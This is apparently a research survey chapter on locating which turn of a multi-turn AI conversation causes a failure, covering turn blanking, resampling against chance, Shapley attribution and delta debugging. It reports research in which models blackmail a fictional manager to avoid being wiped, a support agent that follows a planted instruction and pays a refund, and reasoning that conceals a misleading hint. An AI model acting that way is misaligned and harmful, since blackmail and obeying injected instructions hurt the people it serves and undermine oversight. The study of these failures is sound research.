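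An assistant that uses tools can depend completely on its earlier turns. *tau2-bench* is a simulated customer service desk where an agent runs diagnostic checks to fix a caller's phone problem. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that three models solved between 68 and 79 percent of the benchmark's cases with the full history, and none without their own earlier turns. The results of the checks were recorded only in those turns, so the agents repeated the checks until they ran out of steps. Blanking all the earlier assistant turns in such a conversation shows that the agent needed the recorded results, but not whether one of them was wrong.

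Li and colleagues also tested whether blanking helps only because it shortens the context. They chose 300 of the conversations they had already blanked, before seeing any results with longer placeholders, and repeated "Acknowledged." until each placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. In the 264 conversations that gave usable results, the short placeholders raised the score by .069 and the long ones by .068. Length therefore doesn't explain the gain, although replies made of one repeated word are unusual in a conversation.

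### Rescued and harmed conversations

For the tasks with right or wrong answers, Li and colleagues counted how many conversations changed outcome when they blanked out the earlier assistant turns. Of the 595 that had originally failed, 303 (51 percent) succeeded. Of the 1,329 that had originally succeeded, 195 (15 percent) failed. These counts alone do not show that the earlier replies caused half of the original failures.

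But some conversations would have changed without any edit. If blanking had no effect, the recorded answer and the new answer would be two draws from the same distribution, and on average as many conversations would go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If 195 had changed in each direction, blanking would have "rescued" 33 percent of the failures without changing the average score. The rescue rate looks high partly because the recorded answers included fewer failures than successes.

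The difference between the two counts is more informative. Rescues outnumbered harms by 108 among 1,924 conversations, a net gain of 5.6 percentage points. Chance changes tend to cancel out in this figure, as they do in the average gain of .027, because Li and colleagues included successes as well as failures. We can't tell how many of the 303 rescues blanking caused. Some of the 195 harms must have been real effects too, given how much blanking hurt on Code.

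### Blanking one reply at a time

Blanking all the earlier assistant replies at once doesn't show which one mattered, so Li and colleagues also used Turn Surgery, which blanks one reply at a time and measures the recorded-user effect.

They applied it only to conversations that had gone badly. For tasks with right or wrong answers, this meant the model had solved the task in one message but failed it over several. For graded tasks, it meant the score had dropped by at least .10. They found 977 such conversations and, before seeing any results, selected 237 spread across models and tasks. Blanking each non-final reply in turn gave 1,440 usable replays, about six per conversation.

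In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7 percent), at least one replay scored higher than the original. In 100 of those 151, blanking any one of several replies raised the score. In 76 of the 157 conversations with right or wrong answers (48.4 percent), at least one replay turned the failure into a success. In an average conversation, blanking a reply raised the score in 31.5 percent of positions, lowered it in 10.8 percent and left it the same in the rest.

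A reply's position was only weakly related to its importance. Replies nearer the start of a conversation were slightly more likely to matter (a correlation of −.139 between position and effect), and distance from the final request was almost unrelated to the effect (−.005). Li and colleagues conclude that the influence of earlier replies is spread over many conversations and often over several turns within one conversation.

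### Six chances to succeed

The 48.4 percent figure is the most striking result, but it has a problem. Each failed conversation got about six new attempts, and a single success was enough to count it as reversible. Suppose that a failed conversation has a 10 percent chance of succeeding when the model simply runs it again with nothing changed. The chance that all six attempts fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times, so

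chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.9^6 = 0.47

That is almost exactly what Li and colleagues found. The result is sensitive to the assumed rate:

| Chance of success on one unedited replay | Chance of at least one success in six |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 74% |

The calculation assumes that all conversations have the same chance of succeeding without an edit. If half of them had a 20 percent chance and the other half had none, the average would still be 10 percent, but only 37 percent of conversations would show a reversal. Luck could therefore explain the whole figure or only a modest part, depending on how often these conversations succeed when replayed unedited. Li and colleagues report no unedited replays, so we can't tell from their results how much luck explains.

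Other work suggests that the rate can vary a lot. Canale and Soulis kept only persistent failures, and those conversations still succeeded 3.5 percent of the time without help. At that rate, about 19 percent of conversations would succeed at least once in six attempts. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports results on about 20 sharded problems per task that GPT-5-mini usually failed. In what appear to be unedited replays of the final turn, the model succeeded on 4 percent of the database problems, 16 percent of the code problems, 35 percent of the function calls and 60 percent of the arithmetic problems.

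Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes lucky successes rarer but doesn't rule them out. Laban and Hayashi also set it to zero and still found a gap of about 30 points between better and worse runs of the same sharded task. Some of that gap came from their simulated user, whose messages could also change between runs, whereas the user's messages in Turn Surgery stay the same.

Luck matters more here because only failed conversations were chosen. Some of these will be conversations that the model usually gets right but happened to get wrong that time, and they tend to succeed when run again, an effect called regression to the mean. The model had also already solved every right-or-wrong task when it was given in a single message, so the failures were on problems within its ability.

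Selection also affects the average result in Turn Surgery. Blanking one reply raised the score by an average of .148, with each conversation weighted equally. But 157 conversations originally scored 0 and couldn't score any lower, so every chance change in them counts as an improvement. If unedited replays of those conversations succeeded 10 percent of the time, they would show an average gain of .10.

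The graded tasks are even easier to "improve" by luck. A caption's score depends on its overlap with a reference text, so it can change whenever the model words the caption differently. If each replay were equally likely to score slightly higher or lower, 98 percent of conversations would have at least one higher score in six attempts. Subtracting the right-or-wrong conversations from the totals leaves 80 graded conversations, of which 75, or 94 percent, had at least one higher score. Ignoring changes of .01 or less only reduces the count to 72.

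Finding several helpful changes in one conversation doesn't show that it had several harmful turns. A conversation that the model gets right half the time will on average succeed in three of six replays, whichever replies the investigator blanks. Chance could also explain the slight tendency for earlier replies to matter more, since the model has to rewrite more of the conversation when an early reply is blanked.

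Li and colleagues' repeat runs give some evidence that the effects were not pure luck, since 43 of the 60 changes they retested had the same kind of effect all three times. If each edited conversation had only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, very few would have succeeded three times in a row. So at least some of the edited conversations must succeed quite reliably. We don't know whether the unedited ones would succeed as reliably, because the repeat runs covered only the edited versions.

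Running one more replay from each of the same starting points, without edits, would show whether the edits caused the reversals, but it would double the number of runs. If 48 percent of conversations had a reversal with the edits and 15 percent had one without them, the earlier replies would clearly matter. If both figures were around 45 percent, Turn Surgery would mostly be measuring how often the model succeeds on another try.

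### Testing passages against chance

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a smaller experiment that does include a comparison with chance. The experiment tested 111 passages of the assistant's text or code from 30 sharded conversations. For each passage, the model wrote the final reply many times with the passage present and many times with it removed, with everything else unchanged. The effect of a passage is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of replies.

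Three test passages showed that the method could detect real effects. Removing a passage with no content changed accuracy by a statistically insignificant .033. Removing a planted falsehood raised accuracy by .368, and removing a passage that contained the full task and the correct answer lowered it by .447.

Removing a natural passage raised accuracy by only .020 on average. For 16 of the 111 passages, accuracy rose or fell by at least 25 percentage points, but with the same number of runs, chance alone would produce about 9 changes of that size. The excess is statistically significant (p = .017), so some passages probably do matter. But more than half of the large effects could be noise, and the experiment doesn't show which ones.

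This supports a weaker version of Li and colleagues' conclusion, in which a minority of earlier passages have a real effect and most have little or none. It covers only direct effects.

The same paper also shows how much the choice of conversations can matter. On database problems that GPT-5-mini usually failed, removing all the assistant's turns raised accuracy from 4 to 32 percent. On the complete set of problems, with a different model and with the conversations run from the start, accuracy rose from 56 to 69 percent, less than half the gain. On code problems that GPT-5-mini usually failed, removing the assistant's turns raised accuracy from 16 to 74 percent, but Li and colleagues found that blanking them lowered scores on Code across all their conversations. The experiments used different models, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Even so, anyone who looked only at failures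 would have concluded that earlier replies greatly reduce accuracy on code problems.

### Broken instructions and contradictions

These experiments nearly always measure whether the final answer was correct or which of two replies a judge preferred. None uses a broken instruction or a contradiction as its outcome. The closest is Huang and colleagues' count, made by a model reading transcripts, of replies that followed an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction.

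Results for correct answers may not carry over to these other failures. In a sharded task, every message adds to one problem, and the final answer should use all of them. The nut allergy in the dinner conversation is a standing condition unrelated to most of the messages after it. The assistant's earlier replies could help by repeating the condition, as a good summary at A3 would have done, and blanking them would then remove a useful reminder. They could also do harm by leaving it out. Li and colleagues' method could test for either effect with little change, as long as the investigator set the rule for scoring A8 in advance and compared the blanked replays with unedited ones.

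### Rewriting a user's message

Unlike all of these experiments, which change what the assistant wrote, *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) changes what the user wrote, and for a different purpose. It is a benchmark for assistants that look things up with online tools, and a language model plays the user. A badly behaved simulated user could make an assistant look worse than it is, so an added step checks each user message against the conversation so far and rewrites it if it has a defect, such as repeating an earlier request or ignoring something the assistant has already said.

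The test of this step covered 1,272 simulated user messages. The checker flagged 543 and rewrote 536 of them, and both versions of each rewritten message followed the same conversation. An automatic count found 335 defects in these messages before rewriting and 197 after. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, people preferred the new version in 76.

This comparison shows that the rewritten messages were usually better, but not whether an assistant that received them then did better. Gholami and colleagues also report that ratings of whole dialogues barely change when a single message is repaired. To find out whether the word "pesto" at U5 led to the walnut sauce, an investigator would also have to let the assistant answer both versions and score A8 each time.

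## Redrawing a turn and separating its effect from chance

Unlike the "Acknowledged." placeholder that Li and colleagues used, a resampled reply is one that the model could have written itself. To test A3 in the dinner conversation, an investigator would:

1. keep U1 to U3, A1 and A2 as recorded;
2. have the model write a new A3;
3. send the recorded U4, have the model write a new A4, and continue like this up to A8;
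4. score the new A8;
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and note the share of failures.

A second set of replays, also unedited, keeps the recorded A3 and regenerates everything from A4 onwards. Suppose 60 percent of the first set fail and 80 percent of the second. The recorded summary then made the failure 20 percentage points more likely than a typical summary from this model would. These rates fit the invented ones used earlier (80 percent unsafe with the faulty summary, 20 percent with a corrected one) if one new summary in three mentions the allergy.

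Shah calls redrawing a turn the "null intervention" because nothing changes except the draw. The investigator can't accidentally add advice, as they might when editing the turn.

### Why harmless early turns look like causes

Shah's software redraws each step of a failed run and compares the new failure rate with the recorded failure, without using the second set of replays. Shah points out that redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so a harmless early step gets credit for rescues that happen later.

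Take the support agent that follows a planted instruction and pays out a refund. The failure rates here are invented.

| First step redrawn | Failure rate | Change from the recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| Decide to refund | 40% | −60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The agent looks up the order in much the same way every time, so redrawing the lookup helps only because the agent then gets another try at the decision. The lookup therefore seems to matter as much as the decision, and the size of the effect isn't enough to tell which step caused the failure.

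Shah's solution is the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which redrawing still changes the chance of failure. In practice, this is the latest step where the 95 percent confidence interval for the change excludes zero. Here, this method correctly identifies the decision to refund.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule works for the refund because nothing after the decision could have prevented the failure. In the dinner conversation, the model still has a one-in-five chance of suggesting a safe sauce at A8, even after the faulty summary.

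| First turn redrawn | Failure rate | Change from the recorded failure | Effect of keeping this turn as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60% | −40 points | 0 |
| A2 | 60% | −40 points | 0 |
| A3 | 60% | −40 points | +20 points |
| A4 to A7 (each) | 80% | −20 points | 0 |
| A8 | 80% | −20 points | +20 points |

The rule's answer now depends on how many replays the investigator runs. Suppose the investigator runs ten for each turn and the counts match the true rates, so six of ten fail when A3 is redrawn and eight of ten fail when A8 is redrawn. The investigator can compute a simple bootstrap interval by drawing many new sets of ten from each turn's results, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the failure rate varies. About 11 percent of the sets drawn from the A8 results contain only failures. The interval for A8 therefore includes "no change", and the point of commitment is A3.

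With 20 replays and 16 failures, only about 1 percent of the sets contain nothing but failures, so the interval now excludes zero and the point of commitment moves to A8. With 100 replays, four lucky successes at A8 are enough to move it. Collecting more data therefore gives the investigator an answer that is less useful for fixing the assistant.

The failure became certain at A8, because the conversation could still have ended well until the model wrote that last reply. A8 is therefore technically a correct answer, but a developer usually wants to know where the failure began. The two turns are the same only if the assistant has no chance of recovering once the failure has begun.

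The published tests couldn't have revealed this weakness. Shah validated the method on small artificial systems with a planted cause. In one of them, the middle of three steps determines the outcome, and the rule finds that step because redrawing anything after it has no significant effect. Shah reports no accuracy figures for real agent failures, and the demonstrations use simulated tools.

### Comparing neighbouring turns

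The last column of the dinner table shows a better comparison. Let F(k) be the failure rate when the model redraws Ak and all its later replies. Keeping the recorded Ak and redrawing the rest gives F(k+1), so

effect of the recorded Ak = F(k+1) − F(k)

For A1 the effect is 60 − 60 = 0 points, so the harmless early turn no longer looks like a cause. For A3 it is 80 − 60 = 20 points. No turns remain to redraw after A8, so the first term is the recorded outcome and the effect is 100 − 80 = 20 points. The effects add up to 40 points, the full difference between the recorded failure (100 percent) and the 60 percent failure rate of a conversation redrawn from the start.

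A3 and A8 tie for different reasons. The recorded A3 left out something that every later reply needed, while at A8 the model missed its one-in-five chance of a safe sauce. Because their numbers are the same, the investigator has to read both replies to tell a faulty reply from bad luck.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for agents that use tools. It restores the state the agent saw at some point in a failed run, gives the agent the recorded messages up to that point with nothing added, and lets it continue many times. The value of that point is the share of continuations that succeed. The decisive step is the one where the value drops most, and the method searches for it by repeatedly halving the stretch of the run that contains the drop.

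A separate test finds the *point of no return*, the earliest point where the chance of success is reliably below 15 percent. The test uses up to 24 continuations and a one-sided 95 percent upper limit. One success in 24 would put that limit at about 17 percent, so all 24 have to fail. The dinner conversation has no such point before A8, because its chance of success stays at 20 percent, but its decisive step could still be A3. Finding the decisive step and the point of no return separately avoids the problem with Shah's rule, which uses one answer for both.

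Halving saves a lot of work, but it can miss a harmful turn if a later turn repairs most of the damage, because the two ends of the stretch then look alike.

### Resampling sentences within a model's reasoning

The most detailed resampling experiments use reasoning models rather than conversations. These models write out a long piece of working before they answer, and researchers redraw one sentence of it at a time. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They chose one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. At each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence kept and 100 times with it redrawn.

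Their measure of importance compares the final answers in the two conditions:

importance of sentence S = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible answers, where p and q are an answer's probabilities in the first and second sets. It is zero if both sets have the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions become more different. It is never negative, so a sentence that fixes a solution can score as high as one that ruins it.

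A redrawn sentence often means the same as the original, and then it gives little evidence of what would happen without the original. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the redrawn sentences whose meaning is far enough from the original, as measured by a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. In the dinner example, this would mean keeping only the new summaries that mention the allergy. The failure rate after redrawing A3 would then be 20 percent instead of 60, and the importance of the recorded A3 would rise from 0.10 to 0.83.

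The filter shrinks the sample, since only about 27 of 82 new summaries would pass it. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten redrawn sentences differ from the original. The summaries that pass may also differ in other ways. A summary that mentions the allergy may be longer and more careful in general, which could account for some of its benefit.

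Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than sentences that carried out a calculation. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was at first heading for the wrong answer, 20, and its expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and its expected accuracy rose sharply. It eventually reached the right answer, 19.

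An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, so it misses the role of sentence 13. After sentence 13, the model has planned the conversion but hasn't done it, so the plan appears to make no difference. A frozen continuation can miss a turn's effect for a similar reason.

A second, smaller model showed similar patterns, but it was tested on the same ten questions, so the evidence is still narrow. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary and say their method doesn't fully handle cases where any one of several sentences would have been enough to produce the answer.

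### Removed content that comes back

If you remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again a few lines later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this with a fictional scenario in which an assistant reads a company's emails. It learns that a manager called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. For each of four models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and redrew every sentence 100 times.

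They measured a sentence's *resilience*, the number of rounds of redrawing it took before its content stopped reappearing. In each round, they redrew the sentence and looked for the closest match anywhere in the new text. If they found one, they redrew from there in the next round. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", usually disappeared after one to four rounds, while planning statements were harder to remove.

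Macar and colleagues then measured importance again, using only continuations in which the removed content never came back. All types of sentence had looked about equally important on the simpler measure, but on this stricter one, planning sentences stood out and self-preservation statements had almost no effect (0.001 to 0.003). If removed content often returns, a single redraw makes an important sentence look weak, because the continuations meant to lack that content often still contain it.

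The stricter measure has its own weakness. It selects continuations by what happened after the redraw, so it can exaggerate the importance of the redrawn turn. Suppose an investigator redraws A3 and keeps only the replays in which no later reply omits the allergy. In many of those replays, the model would have mentioned the allergy at A5 or A7 by chance, and the conversation might have ended safely whatever A3 contained.

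In the same paper, inserted sentences changed the rate of blackmail much more when the model itself had produced them at that very point in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts. Sentences that were handwritten, or that came from other models or from the same model in another context, had very little effect. The sentences that the model had produced at that point removed the blackmail completely for some targets.

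The text right after each insertion gives a less clear-cut result. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 percent of the handwritten sentences and 11.4 percent of its own. But it changed its plan about equally often, after 64.7 percent of the handwritten sentences and 67.4 percent of its own. So the model did react to handwritten text, even though that text rarely changed the ending. If replies in a conversation behave the same way, a handwritten correction to A3 that makes no difference is only weak evidence that A3 was harmless.

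### From sentences to turns

The procedure needs little change to work on conversations. A turn takes the place of a sentence, and a conversation with eight replies needs far fewer comparisons than a solution with 144 sentences. Content can still return, so after redrawing A3, an investigator should check whether the new A4 to A7 leave out the allergy again. If they do, a failure at A8 doesn't rule out the original summary as the cause.

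The filter for meaning would need changing, because two dinner summaries that differ only in a line about nuts would score as nearly identical on a general measure of similarity. The investigator would have to check for the allergy directly.

The results may not carry over to conversations, which neither *Thought Anchors* nor *Thought Branches* tested. A model writes its reasoning as one continuous text, but in a conversation, recorded user messages come between its replies and can bring back an old mistake or correct it. A user who asks "and what about the second sauce?" in U6 will push the model back towards the recorded version even after A3 is redrawn. Nobody has measured how often removed content returns under these conditions.

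Another experiment by Macar and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that every failure has one responsible turn. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions where the hint had misled the model, and for each they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, pasted in the first part of that reasoning, and let the model finish it 100 times.

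The more of the reasoning they pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. In most cases the rate climbed gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. If an assistant drifts from an instruction in the same way, F will rise by a few points at each turn. The largest rise will then be partly due to chance, so naming that turn as the cause would be misleading.

### Why replies vary even at temperature zero

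Resampling needs a temperature above zero, because at zero the new A3 would nearly always match the old one. It can still differ at zero, as the 80 different answers about Richard Feynman showed.

This variation comes from rounding, since computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits. If only three digits fit, 1230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1250 instead of 1253.4. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10^20 + 0.1) - 10^20 gives 0, while (10^20 - 10^20) + 0.1 gives 0.1.

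Thinking Machines multiplied a single row of a matrix on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row. On a shared server, the batch depends on what other people are asking at that moment, which the transcript doesn't include. Thinking Machines reject the common explanation that results vary because graphics processors do many additions in parallel, in an order that depends on which finishes first. When they repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, they got exactly the same result each time.

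Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's final answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 percent. They also report that a model groups its sums differently when it reads 100 tokens and writes 50 than when it reads all 150. The model wrote A3 token by token in the original conversation, but in a replay the server may read A3 as part of the input, so even an unedited replay can start from slightly different numbers.

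Software that gives the same result regardless of batch has existed since 2025, but it is slow. In a test by Thinking Machines, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with their improved version. *CoRun* (2026) reports that such software reduces a server's maximum token output by up to 74 percent. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed exact repeatability slowed every other request in its batch, and total output fell by 56 percent. The paper suggests this is why people mostly use exact repeatability for debugging and verification.

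Reproducing output exactly may soon take less extra time. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of the fast routines already give consistent results, and that results vary because the server switches between routines as the load changes, so their system fixes the choice in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the exact modes of two widely used serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. With saved random seeds, it reproduced the output of a 70-billion-parameter model bit for bit under different loads. The system helps only people who run their own models.

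Running a model alone on one's own machine doesn't guarantee an exact replay either. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly, but *Same Request, Different Answer* shows that this can depend on what the server did beforehand. Even with a fixed seed, reusing earlier computations made a second run differ from the first in 9 to 78 percent of tasks, depending on the setup.

In one setup, most of the variation came from a store of past conversations that llama.cpp keeps by default. Turning it off reduced the number of differing tasks from 31 of 80 to one. The program's command for erasing its cache reported success but left the contents in place. Someone who replays conversations locally would do better to start a fresh server for each run or force the program to recompute everything.

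Exact repeatability can also make an irrelevant edit look like a fix. On a perfectly repeatable system at temperature zero, every unedited replay of the dinner conversation would end with walnut sauce. Any change that tipped one close decision between two tokens, even an extra comma in A3, might then seem to have fixed the problem. Because the unedited replays are identical, they can't show how fragile the failure was. To find out, the investigator needs a temperature above zero with many different seeds, or a set of harmless edits to compare with the real one. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, so rounding differences need separate treatment.

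### How many replays are enough

How many replays would it take to show that redrawing A3 lowers the failure rate from 80 to 60 percent? A common standard is a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of replays needed in each condition is then

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

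In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, and 0.7 is the average of the two failure rates. Testing one turn takes 164 replays in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, small effects take many more replays to detect.

| Failure rate with the turn kept | Failure rate with the turn redrawn | Replays per condition |
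|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 |
| 80% | 40% | 23 |
| 80% | 60% | 82 |
| 80% | 70% | 294 |

With five replays on each side, as in Canale and Soulis's benchmark, an investigator would detect the fall from 80 to 60 percent only about 3 percent of the time. The benchmark can average over many failures, which isn't possible for an investigator with one conversation.

Testing every turn further increases the number of replays needed. The dinner conversation has seven neighbouring pairs to compare, from F(1) and F(2) to F(7) and F(8). If no turn mattered and the tests were independent, at least one of the seven would come out positive about 30 percent of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by seven, which raises the requirement from 82 to about 130 replays.

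The investigator can use each set of replays in two comparisons, so they need eight sets, or 1,040 replays. A replay from A1 requires eight new replies, falling to one for a replay from A8, so a single short conversation takes 4,680 replies in total. With the same correction, picking out one of 144 sentences in a piece of reasoning would take about 200 continuations per condition, twice as many as Bogdan and colleagues used. Their main findings need fewer because they average over many sentences of the same type.

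An investigator can use fewer replays by running a few for every turn, picking the turn with the largest apparent effect, and testing it again with a full set of new replays. The new set is essential because the largest effect in a small first round is probably partly due to chance.

All these replays describe one conversation. To learn whether incomplete summaries cause trouble in general, a developer can instead replay many conversations once or twice each. Macar and colleagues took a similar approach in a study of how a model judges job applications. For each version of an application, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning, redrew only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. One redraw provides almost no information about a single sentence, but combining hundreds of them gave a usable estimate for each group. For the dinner assistant, the developer could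 run one or two replays from each of several hundred planning conversations and group the summaries by whether they mention the guests' dietary needs.

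## Turns that act together and the cost of testing combinations

Most tests so far change one turn at a time. That can mislead when two turns act together, because the effect of changing one then depends on the other. Two versions of the dinner conversation, again with invented failure rates, show the problem. In both, the investigator changes only the suspect turns, keeps the rest as recorded and has the model write A8 again.

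In the first version, the walnut sauce depends on both the summary without the allergy (A3) and the request for "something like pesto" (U5). The failure rate is 0.8 with both turns as recorded. It falls to 0.1 if the investigator corrects the summary, changes the request to "a green herb sauce", or does both. Each change alone therefore lowers the rate by 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, twice the reduction from changing both turns.

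In the second version, the wording of U5 doesn't matter, but the assistant summarizes the plan again at A6 and leaves out the allergy a second time. The failure rate is 0.8 whether one or both summaries omit the allergy, so correcting only A3 or only A6 has no effect. Correcting both lowers the rate to 0.1. Someone who tested each turn separately would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the failure.

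### The but-for test

Lawyers often decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the act. Changing one turn and replaying the conversation applies the same test to a failure rate. The test works well in the first version of the dinner. Changing either A3 or U5 alone makes the failure much rarer, so both are causes, though their effects are not shares of one total.

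In the second version neither summary passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a common example, two people throw stones at a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that neither stone broke it. One remedy is to count a turn as a cause if changing it makes a difference under some setting of the other turns. A3 then counts as a cause, because changing it makes a difference once A6 is correct. However, the investigator has to test combinations of turns to find that setting.

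Regenerating the later replies shows whether a repeated mistake overdetermines the failure. If the model left out the allergy at A6 only because it had done so at A3, correcting A3 also corrects A6 and the failure rate falls. The rate hardly changes if the model would have left it out at A6 anyway.

### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a way to divide a joint effect. The investigator starts with all the suspect turns changed and puts the recorded versions back one at a time, noting how much each one raises the failure rate. A turn's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. If v(S) is the failure rate with the turns in set S as recorded and the other suspects changed, the value of turn i among n suspects is

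φ(i) = sum over every set S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of turns in S. Two turns have only two orders. In the first version, putting A3 back before U5 adds nothing and putting it back after U5 adds 0.7, so its value is (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35. In the second version, A3 adds 0.7 if it goes back before A6 and nothing if it goes back after, which is 0.35 again. The other turn in each pair also gets 0.35.

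The values always add up to the full difference between the recorded and the fully changed conversation, here 0.7. This avoids the double counting in the first version and gives both summaries some blame in the second. But the two versions get identical values. The pairwise interaction tells them apart:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The table adds a third conversation, in which the two turns have separate effects.

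| | Both necessary | Either sufficient | Separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, both as recorded | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Failure rate, only one as recorded | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Failure rate, neither as recorded | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Effect of changing one turn | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of each turn | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Interaction | +0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

A developer can't tell from the Shapley values alone how many turns to fix. Fixing one turn removes all the excess failures in the first conversation, none in the second, and half in the third.

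The Shapley values also depend on what the investigator replaces a turn with. Suppose that in the first version the investigator resamples A3 instead of correcting it, and one in three new summaries mentions the allergy. With the pesto request in place, the failure rate after resampling is about 0.57, because most new summaries are as faulty as the old one. A3's Shapley value falls to about 0.12 and U5's rises to about 0.58. The user's reasonable request gets about five times as much blame as the assistant's mistake, only because the assistant makes that mistake so often.

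Shah tested a Shapley estimator on a small artificial system with three steps, where the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. They added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. That total fits a system in which a redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3, which would make the exact value 0.455 for each of the two steps. Redrawing a single step together with everything after it would then give effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.7 for the second, which add up to 1.61, well above the total. Shah reports that the single-step method over-counts here. The estimator works on this system, but Shah describes no test in which either of two steps alone was enough to cause the bad outcome.

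### The number of combinations

The number of tests grows quickly as the combinations get larger. The table assumes 20 suspect turns and 20 replays per condition, although detecting small effects takes many more replays.

| What the investigator changes | Conditions | Replays |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn on its own | 20 | 400 |
| Each pair of turns | 190 | 3,800 |
| Each set of three | 1,140 | 22,800 |
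| Every possible subset | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

At ten seconds per replay, the replays in the last row would take one machine more than six years. Testing every pair is feasible and would find the cause of the failure in the second dinner conversation, but a conversation with three faulty summaries would require testing sets of three. Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Among 190 pairs with no real effect, nine or ten would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

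Software engineers faced this problem long before chat assistants existed. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a new release of a debugging program that differed from the old one in 178,000 lines and no longer worked with Zeller's own software. If every combination of changes could give any result, the only option would be to test them all. Zeller's method found the responsible change within a few hours because combinations usually follow some pattern. Each shortcut relies on a different pattern.

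The next table shows what several methods would return for the two dinner conversations if the investigator ran enough replays to remove the noise.

| Method | Main assumption | A3 and U5 both necessary | A3 or A6 sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing one turn at a time | turns act separately | A3 and U5 | nothing |
| Bisection | the failure begins at one turn | U5 | A3 |
| Delta debugging | adding a recorded turn never cures the failure | A3 and U5 together | A3 or A6, not both |
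| Random subsets with a linear fit | effects add up, and few turns matter | equal weights | equal weights |
| Random orders | every subset makes a usable conversation | 0.35 each | 0.35 each |
| Search for a minimal edit | a small edit is enough | A3 alone, or U5 alone | A3 and A6 together |

### Bisection and delta debugging

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* uses bisection, which halves the search range with each test. Here the search starts with every suspect turn changed and restores the recorded turns in order, so 20 turns take about five tests. In the first dinner conversation, the failure appears when U5 is restored, and the search stops there without identifying A3. In the second, the failure appears when A3 is restored, so the search never reaches A6.

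Zeller's method, delta debugging, can find changes that cause a failure only in combination. In one of his examples, eight changes separate a working program from a broken one, and the program breaks only if changes 3 and 6 are both present. The method first tests changes 1 to 4, then 5 to 8. The program works both times, so the failure requires something from each half. The method then searches each half while keeping all the changes from the other half in place. It finds both changes in seven tests. If turns A3 and U5 caused a failure only in combination, it would find them the same way.

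The method guarantees a minimal set of causes only if three conditions hold. The first, which Zeller calls monotony, is that if a set of changes causes the failure, every set containing it does too. Conversations can easily violate this condition. For example, if the recorded A5 mentions a "nut-free dessert", restoring A5 may lead the model to take the allergy into account and so prevent the failure.

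The second condition, unambiguity, rules out two separate sets that each cause the failure, so the second dinner conversation violates it. If A3 and A6 fall in different halves, the first half fails on its own, and the search continues there and returns A3 without searching the half that contains A6. For such cases, Zeller advises undoing the first set and running the search again. That would work for the dinner conversation, because it still fails after the investigator corrects A3, and the second search would find A6. An investigator who stopped after the first search would wrongly report A3 as the only cause.

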